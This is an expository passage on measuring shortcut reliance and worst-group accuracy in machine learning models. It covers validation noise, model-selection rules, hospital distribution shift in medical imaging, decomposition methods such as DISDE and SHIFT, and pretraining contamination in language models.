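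A developer with group labels can reweight a confounded validation set to estimate balanced accuracy, but this doesn't remove the noise that comes from having few conflicting images. Suppose a model's accuracy is 99% on images where the shortcut agrees with the label (A) and 60% on images where it conflicts (B). With 1,000 validation images, the average of A and B has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points if 50 images conflict and 1.1 points if 500 do.

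The simple formula fails for very small groups. If a model gets both images in a group of two wrong, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the accuracy were known exactly. The Wilson interval, which works better with small samples, runs from 0% to 66%. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) use Wilson intervals for accuracies in *meval*, a toolbox for comparing a medical model's accuracy across patient groups, and let the user set a minimum group size. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) tested intervals based on the simpler normal approximation in simulations. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time for groups of 10 and 95.6% of the time for groups of 200.

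A rare group may also be missing from the validation set. If the group's share of the data is g, a random validation set of n examples contains none of it with probability (1 − g)ⁿ. In simulations for *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets* (2026), a group with a share of 0.5% was absent from 2,206 of 4,096 validation sets of 128 examples, from 326 sets of 512 examples, and from no sets of 2,048 examples. When the group was absent, the selection rule fell back on overall loss, and in one case this reversed the comparison between two methods.

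None of these calculations helps if the rare examples are unrepresentative. In *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026), the observed minority examples did not reflect the whole minority population. Held-out sets from the same data overstated performance and favoured models that had overfitted to those examples.

### Why the lowest group accuracy is biased downwards

Worst-group accuracy is also biased downward, because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups, and each group has 56 evaluation images. The standard error of each group's measured accuracy is 5.3 points, so the reported worst-group accuracy will be about 74.5% on average, even though no group is truly worse than the others.

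Measured worst-group accuracy is biased downward, and the bias is larger when groups are small. If two groups have two images each and the model's true accuracy is 40% on both, the lower of the two measured accuracies averages 22%. The bias almost disappears when accuracy on one group is far below the rest, because noise then rarely changes which group comes last. The bias therefore mostly affects models that are about equally accurate on all groups, and it can make them look as if they still rely on a shortcut.

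Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that measures of how much accuracy differs between groups, such as the highest group accuracy minus the lowest, exaggerate the true differences, particularly when some groups are small. Bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, is not enough to fix this. Resampling adds more noise, and the resulting intervals miss the true value far more often than they should. Lum and colleagues propose using the variance between groups instead, corrected for noise from both the original sampling and the resampling. In their example with income data, differences that had seemed statistically significant no longer were after correction.

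Taking the lowest group accuracy on the validation set underestimates each candidate model's worst-group accuracy, but choosing the model with the highest such score biases the selected model's estimate upward. These errors may not cancel, so a final estimate needs test data that played no part in the choice.

### Selection with and without group labels

Two older studies showed how much the selection rule matters. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, trying 50 random settings per method and dataset, with five runs of each. The table shows worst-group test accuracy for five of the methods, averaged over the four datasets. The last column is calculated from the drops they report.

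| Method | Group labels in training | Selected by worst-group validation accuracy | Selected by average validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Reweighting the classes | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Subsampling the groups | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

For all seven methods, selecting models by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.4 to 24.4 points. ERM that used group labels only for model selection scored 8 points higher than group DRO that used them only for training. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most in model selection.

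Idrissi and colleagues' ERM network reached 85.5% on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 63.7% for Sagawa and colleagues' network. Both teams selected by worst-group validation accuracy, so the selection rule can't explain the difference. Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely, varying the batch size as well as the learning rate and the penalty, and presumably found settings the smaller search missed. An ERM baseline is hard to interpret without knowing how widely its settings were searched.

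*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) treats the rule for selecting a model as part of the learning method, because every rule depends on an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. It describes three rules. The first pools held-out data from all the training environments, which is appropriate if the test data are similar to the training data. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and averages the accuracies on the omitted ones, which is appropriate if the training and test environments are drawn from the same distribution of environments. The third uses data from the test environment itself. The researchers call this an "oracle" and don't consider it valid for benchmarking. To limit its advantage, they allowed it only 20 evaluations on the test environment and no early stopping.

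Validating on a left-out environment helps only if the correlation differs enough between environments. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule scores 90% and 80% in the two training environments. The best colour-blind predictor scores 75%, so the colour rule beats it whichever environment the developer leaves out.

The make-up of the validation set can substitute for group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) tests a method that takes reference examples from the validation set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.9% with group labels and 89.3% when the researchers ignored them, used the whole validation set as the reference and selected models by average validation accuracy. They say the loss was small because the validation set is representative of the test set. But someone had to know the backgrounds to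 build that set, so its proportions still contained group information. The result gives no reason to expect the same from a randomly split, confounded validation set.

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy for model selection when there are no group labels. This can work if the shortcut causes errors mainly in one class, as in CelebA, where it causes errors on blond men. It fails for the made-up bird data, where a classifier that uses only the background scores 95% on both classes.

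### What to report

Readers can check for many of these problems if a paper gives the number of examples in each group for the training, validation and test sets. From the counts, they can tell how noisy each group accuracy is and whether the correlation is still present in validation. They can also spot mistakes, such as the swapped group names in Idrissi and colleagues' table of group counts. The table lists 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water, but anyone who knows the dataset's counts can easily see that these should be 3,498 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land.

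A report should state how it weights each average. On the Blond test set, Delzer and Bender report an accuracy of 80.3% for one network when every image counts equally and 72.7% when every group counts equally. If a report gives the accuracy of every group, with an interval, readers can calculate whichever average they need.

The selection rule includes the score used, the data it came from, the number of settings tried and whether it also determined when to stop training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* recommends that researchers label any result selected using test-environment data. The paper also repeats its whole study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so that its error bars include chance variation in the search. The binomial formula omits this variation. For group DRO on Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.4 points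 between runs, while the sampling error from 642 test images is only 1.3 points.

It also helps to state which labels each method used at each stage. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts the methods it compares into those that use group labels in training, those that use them only in validation, and those that use none. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* has a similar table and selects every model by worst-group accuracy, including models from methods designed to work without group labels. This makes the comparison fair, but a developer without group labels should expect lower accuracy than the paper reports.

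## Test data that differ from the training data in more than the spurious feature

The gap formula works only if the training and test data differ solely in their mix of agreeing and conflicting examples. This is nearly true of Waterbirds and CLEVR-Hans because researchers built them that way. A new hospital has different scanners, patients and doctors writing the reports from which the labels come, and any of these differences can lower accuracy.

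*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review, describes a network that Harper and colleagues tested on older trauma patients. Its specificity (the share of patients without the condition that it correctly identifies as not having it) fell from 94% to 70%, while its sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition that it detects) hardly changed. The network may have relied on a spurious feature that differs in older patients, but the drop may also have come from age-related changes in anatomy or from worse scans.

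### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested the networks on new X-rays from both places and on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH data and 1.0% in the Indiana data. A neural network trained on both sources had an AUC of 93.1% on new images from those sources and 81.5% on the Indiana images.

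Memorised training images can't explain this drop, because the network wasn't trained on either test set. Beyond that, the two figures show only that 93.1% is a poor guide to performance in Indiana. The Indiana patients were all outpatients, while most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. People also labelled the Indiana images, while software labelled the others. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility.

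The argument for a shortcut depends on further evidence. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, gives an AUC of 86.1% on the pooled test set. They also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other regions.

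The pneumonia network had an AUC of 80.5% among Mount Sinai patients and 73.3% among NIH patients, so it ranked patients no better within either training hospital than in Indiana. The pooled AUC is higher because it also compares patients from different hospitals, and in those comparisons the hospital is a strong clue to which patient has pneumonia. Most of the apparent drop in Indiana therefore comes from losing that clue.

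A network can gain part of the advantage on pooled data without learning the link between hospital and disease. A network trained only on Mount Sinai data had an AUC of 86.2% on the pooled set, compared with 80.2% at Mount Sinai and 71.7% at NIH. Perhaps the Mount Sinai images show more signs of illness than the NIH images.

Zech and colleagues tested the link between hospital and pneumonia directly by varying its strength. They built five datasets of 10,000 Mount Sinai and 10,000 NIH patients, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and trained a network on each dataset.

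| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9 | 64.1 |
| 9% | 1% | 86.0 | 65.0 |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9 | 73.2 |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7 | 70.3 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9 | 68.3 |

Internal AUC rises when either hospital has more pneumonia than the other. If the networks simply tended to give Mount Sinai patients higher scores, regardless of which hospital had more pneumonia, AUC would rise in the top rows and fall in the bottom ones, so they must have learned which hospital had more disease. The evidence that this worsened their performance in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 Indiana images were positive and the 95% intervals for 64.1% and 73.2% overlap.

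The network trained only at Mount Sinai still lost 8.5 points at NIH. The loss could come from differences in patients or labels, or from a shortcut within Mount Sinai, but not from a difference between hospitals in the training data. Pneumonia was more common on Mount Sinai's wards (41.1%) than in its emergency department (32.8%), and a network could tell images from the two apart perfectly. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues did not test whether the pneumonia network used the department to predict pneumonia.

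*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a network for tissue images whose diagnoses barely depended on hospital information. When Zhang removed this information from the network's features, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 94.8% to 57.9%, but the AUC for the disease fell only from 98.2% to 96.1%.

### Planting a correlation in real scans

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by selecting real images so that only the correlation changes. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) did this in *SpurBreast* with breast MRI scans from a single institution. The task was to tell image slices with a tumour from slices without one. In one version, every training and validation slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. The test set was 150 other patients,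 selected at random. For comparison, they trained other networks on randomly selected patients.

| Training data for ResNet-50 | Patients | Images | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, small | 150 | 6,490 | 77 | 71 | 77 |
| Random, medium | 400 | 19,252 | 76 | 75 | 77 |
| Label linked to field strength | 400 | 9,562 | 99 | 99 | 52 |
| Label linked to ethnicity | 200 | 4,974 | 97 | 85 | 72 |

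The comparison networks make the diagnosis much stronger than the drop from 99% to 52% would alone. They show that neither the difficulty of the test slices nor a lack of data can explain the 52%, since even 6,490 images are enough to reach 77%. Won and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with different patients and always got a validation accuracy of about 100% and a test accuracy of about 50%.

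Their breakdown of the errors fits the same explanation. They give a positive predictive value of 62% and a negative predictive value of 41%, but the table makes sense only if these are the accuracies on slices with and without tumours. On that reading, the network answered "tumour" for 62% of the slices with a tumour and 59% of those without, so its answers barely depended on whether a tumour was present.

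In the ethnicity set, all tumour slices came from white patients and all others from Asian patients, yet test accuracy was only 5 points lower than with the small random set, which had more images. The ethnicity network's accuracy fell 12 points from training to validation and another 13 from validation to test. Without the comparison networks, a reader might attribute all of the second drop to ethnicity, but the smaller training set may account for some of the low test accuracy.

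*Stable but Wrong* (2026) reports a similar test on chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The researchers selected images so that disease was perfectly correlated with how the X-ray was taken. Accuracy was 97.9% on a validation set with the same correlation and about 40% when the correlation was broken. Because the correlation was perfect in both experiments, the results show that networks can use such clues in real scans, but not how much they do so in ordinary hospital data.

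### Test sets that keep the shortcut

Testing at a new hospital can also make a model look better than it is. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined networks of a kind that many groups published early in the pandemic. The positive training images came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH, so any difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. When tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

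They checked several other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better on the Spanish images. Images chosen for publication might show clearer signs of disease than those of patients who merely tested positive, but the drop remained when Spanish images counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, which lowered the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.6 for the positive image and raised them by 13.9 for the negative one. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. This is direct evidence that the network used the markers, at least for those images.

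However, some potential shortcuts worked in both collections. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from either source, and the patients' position differed between positive and negative images in both. A network using these clues could keep part of its accuracy in Spain without recognising the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This assumes that shortcuts caused the entire drop in performance on the external data. Their checks make that assumption more plausible but can't establish it, because the scanners and patients also changed.

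When pooled data are split at random, any shortcut in them is very likely to appear in both the training and test sets. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used collection of children's chest X-rays with a fixed test set. They trained a classifier on file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy for pneumonia was 99.2% in cross-validation on the training images but 49.6% on the official test set, no better than guessing. Pooling all the images and drawing a new test set at random would carry the file differences into that test set. Two earlier studies that pooled the images reported accuracies of 93.7% and 98.8%. One of Vangala and colleagues' best networks reached 85.8% on the official test set, though the methods also differed.

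The file experiment doesn't prove that image networks use these differences. The same network had an AUC of 97.4% on the official test set, where the file properties were useless, so it must have learned something else. It detected 99.6% of pneumonia cases but classified only 62.6% of healthy children as healthy. The healthy images also differed more between the training and test sets than the pneumonia images did. A classifier could tell training images from test images with an AUC of 89.8% for healthy children, compared with 66.4% for pneumonia cases.

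Part of the networks' error came from the threshold, the score above which a network predicts pneumonia. When Vangala and colleagues set it to match an assumed share of pneumonia cases in the test set, average balanced accuracy rose from 78.7% to 86.3% without any change to the networks. Accuracy can therefore drop because scores are too high or too low overall, even when a model still ranks patients well.

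A test set can fail to reveal overfitting in the same way. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a network with AUCs of 95% to 99% on internal test images but only 64.7% accuracy on 68 clinical cases. The developers had split the data by image, so the same patient could appear in both training and test sets. In an experiment that split the data by patient, the mean F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 93.1% to 62.3%. So some of the apparent failure to transfer to the clinic was overfitting that the internal test had missed. The share of healthy patients also rose from 21% to 51%, which again makes the old threshold unsuitable.

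### Splitting a drop into inputs and labels

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a general method for dividing up a drop in performance, called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). It separates the part due to changes in which inputs occur from the part due to changes in how labels depend on inputs. For example, a new hospital might have older patients, or its doctors might diagnose pneumonia more readily from the same X-ray.

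The comparison needs inputs that occur in both places, since nobody can measure how labels changed for a kind of patient seen at only one hospital. Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one, and let P(x) and Q(x) be how common input x is in each. DISDE defines a shared distribution S, in which the frequency of x is proportional to

P(x)Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

This is large only for inputs that are common in both. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on input x when the label comes from P, and R_Q(x) the same for Q. Writing E for an average over the distribution named beside it, the increase in loss is:

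E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first term changes the inputs from the training mix to the shared one, and the last changes them from the shared mix to the new one, both with the labelling fixed. The middle term changes the labelling while the inputs stay fixed. To estimate the terms, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell which distribution an input came from, and give more weight to the inputs that it can't confidently assign to either distribution.

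In an example from Cai and colleagues, a model predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained in West Virginia, it was 70% accurate on new people there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The three terms were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 points, with standard errors of about 1 point or less, so most of the drop in accuracy came from a changed relation between inputs and labels. Cai and colleagues had caused this change by leaving education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, so people in the two states who match on the remaining inputs are not equally likely to have a job. A new model trained in West Virginia with education included was 70% accurate in Maryland.

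The changed relation in this example came from a missing input, not from reliance on a spurious one. The outer terms don't measure shortcut reliance either, because blurred photographs would increase them for a model that uses only the bird. Where the effect of a shortcut appears also depends on what the developer counts as the input. The invented bird classifier with memorised exceptions loses 19.8 points between confounded held-out and balanced photographs. DISDE would divide that loss as follows:

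| Input | Training mix to shared mix | Changed relation | Shared mix to new mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 3.2 | 0 | 16.6 |
| The background only | 0 | 19.8 | 0 |

The bird determines the label in both sets, so for whole photographs the relation between input and label stays the same and only the frequency of unusual combinations of bird and background changes. Water and land backgrounds are equally common in both sets, but the relation between background and bird differs. The same shortcut therefore counts entirely as a change in inputs when whole photographs are analysed, and entirely as a change in the relation between input and label when only backgrounds are analysed.

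Cai and colleagues found a similar switch in real networks that classify land use from satellite images. They used each network's own features as the input. The changed relation accounted for none of the 7.4-point drop with ERM, but for 5.3 points of the 7.0-point drop with a method that trains features to look alike in old and new images. That method moved most of the drop from one term to another but reduced the total by only 0.4 points.

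DISDE also needs enough overlap between the two sets, and X-rays from different hospitals hardly overlap if a network can almost always identify which hospital they came from. Using other inputs, such as patient records, is an option Cai and colleagues give that may help. The method applies only to losses averaged over examples, so it can't be used for worst-group accuracy or for AUC, the measure in Zech and colleagues' study.

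### Finding the patients who lose most

An average drop in performance can hide a much larger drop among some patients. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) look for such patients with a procedure called SHIFT. The developer first chooses the smallest subgroup size and the smallest loss of performance that matter. SHIFT then tests whether any subgroup of at least that size loses more than that amount, with separate tests for changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and labels. It uses one part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and another part to test it, so that a subgroup that did badly by chance doesn't count.

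If a test finds such a subgroup, SHIFT next checks whether a change in just a few variables could explain the loss. It flags a variable when the data do not rule out that explanation. With little data, it may therefore flag variables that did not contribute to the loss, so each flag is a suggestion to investigate.

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average when they moved the model from an academic hospital to one that serves mainly poorer patients. It fell by 15.4% in a subgroup with 41.8% of the new hospital's patients, enough to account for roughly the whole average drop. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits under both kinds of change. The researchers checked the data preparation and found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they corrected it,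 the test for changed inputs no longer found a significantly affected subgroup.

Retraining with balanced groups would not have been the right response to that problem, because the error was in the data the model received. The model may have used emergency visits exactly as intended. The subgroup search led the researchers to the cause, but only the check of the data preparation confirmed it. A negative result would have been less informative, because in a simulation with 8,000 examples from each source, SHIFT detected a real change in the relation between inputs and labels only 56% of the time.

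### Do benchmarks agree?

Developers often can't isolate a shortcut in their own data, so they may choose a remedy that worked on a public benchmark. Bell and colleagues compared published results for many methods and found that the ranking of methods often differs between benchmarks. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. Scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated, even though worst-group accuracy varied between methods by a similar amount on both.

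They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. ERM must do worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and benchmarks with a similar K, their measure of how much the correlation contributes to the difficulty, must rank methods similarly. ImageNetBG, an image benchmark about backgrounds, meets none of these. MultiNLI and the animals-and-plants dataset meet the first two but not the third. The animals-and-plants dataset has no usable shortcut, so differences between groups and between methods are not enough to show that a dataset tests shortcut reliance.

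The Waterbirds and Citybirds datasets score highest on the third requirement. However, Bell and colleagues made Citybirds by replacing the Waterbirds backgrounds with city and country scenes, so the two are expected to agree, and their agreement probably raises both scores.

They advise developers to calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. On four of eight datasets, this did better than choosing the method with the best average, whether over all benchmarks or only the valid ones. On a fifth, it tied with choosing by the average over valid benchmarks. The gains were often small. On Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household objects from around the world, worst-group accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 58.7% for the method with the best average over all benchmarks. K was low for Dollar Street, and the classifier's errors there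 may be due more to unfamiliar or difficult objects than to a spurious correlation.

### Language models and unknown pretraining data

Text datasets have the same problems. Comments from a new source differ in topic, slang and what counts as toxic. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT, which means they trained it further on a specific task. Its accuracy had a standard deviation between groups of 19.4 points on CivilComments and 10.8 on MultiNLI. K was 1.00 on CivilComments, which suggests that the spurious correlation matters there. K was slightly negative on MultiNLI, although the UNMASK experiments showed that BERT relies on negation words in that dataset.

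The groups that matter may also be unknown. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that if group DRO leaves out a group, the model can do worse on that group than it would under ERM, or else gain nothing over ERM on the objective for the remaining groups. Their method, MARLA, needs no group labels. It finds the directions in a trained network's features along which the network tends to give the correct label a low probability, and adjusts the output only along those directions.

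MARLA was tested on seven datasets, including MultiNLI and CivilComments, on which BERT was fine-tuned. Without group labels, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on five datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. On hospital records, it improved on ERM's 72.1% by 6.1 points. These gains don't show what caused the original errors, because MARLA corrects low-confidence mistakes whether they come from a shortcut, unusual patients or poor labels.

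For a fine-tuned language model, "training accuracy" usually means accuracy on the fine-tuning examples, which are a tiny part of the text the model has learned from. BERT was pretrained on a collection of books and English Wikipedia, but many developers of newer models don't publish their pretraining text. For those models, "held-out" means only that an example was kept out of fine-tuning. It may still have appeared in pretraining, perhaps with its label.

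Earlier exposure to the evaluation examples can distort both parts of the gap. If the model has already seen the confounded held-out examples, its accuracy on them is too high and the overfitting part looks too small. If it has seen the balanced test examples, it may get those where the spurious feature conflicts with the label right from memory, which makes the shortcut part look too small. Newly written test examples avoid this problem, but they may differ in subject and style, so a lower score on them has several possible explanations.

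A model can also learn the shortcut during pretraining. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on sentence pairs in which negation is equally common for every label (p = 0.5). If the model already associates "never" with contradiction, it may still do worse on conflicting pairs. In a network trained from scratch, that gap would have to come from harder examples or worse labels, but here it could come from pretraining. The developer knows p for the fine-tuning data but not for all the pretraining data. Rewriting the same sentence without "never" is still informative, because it tests whether the word affects the finished model's prediction, wherever the model learned the association.
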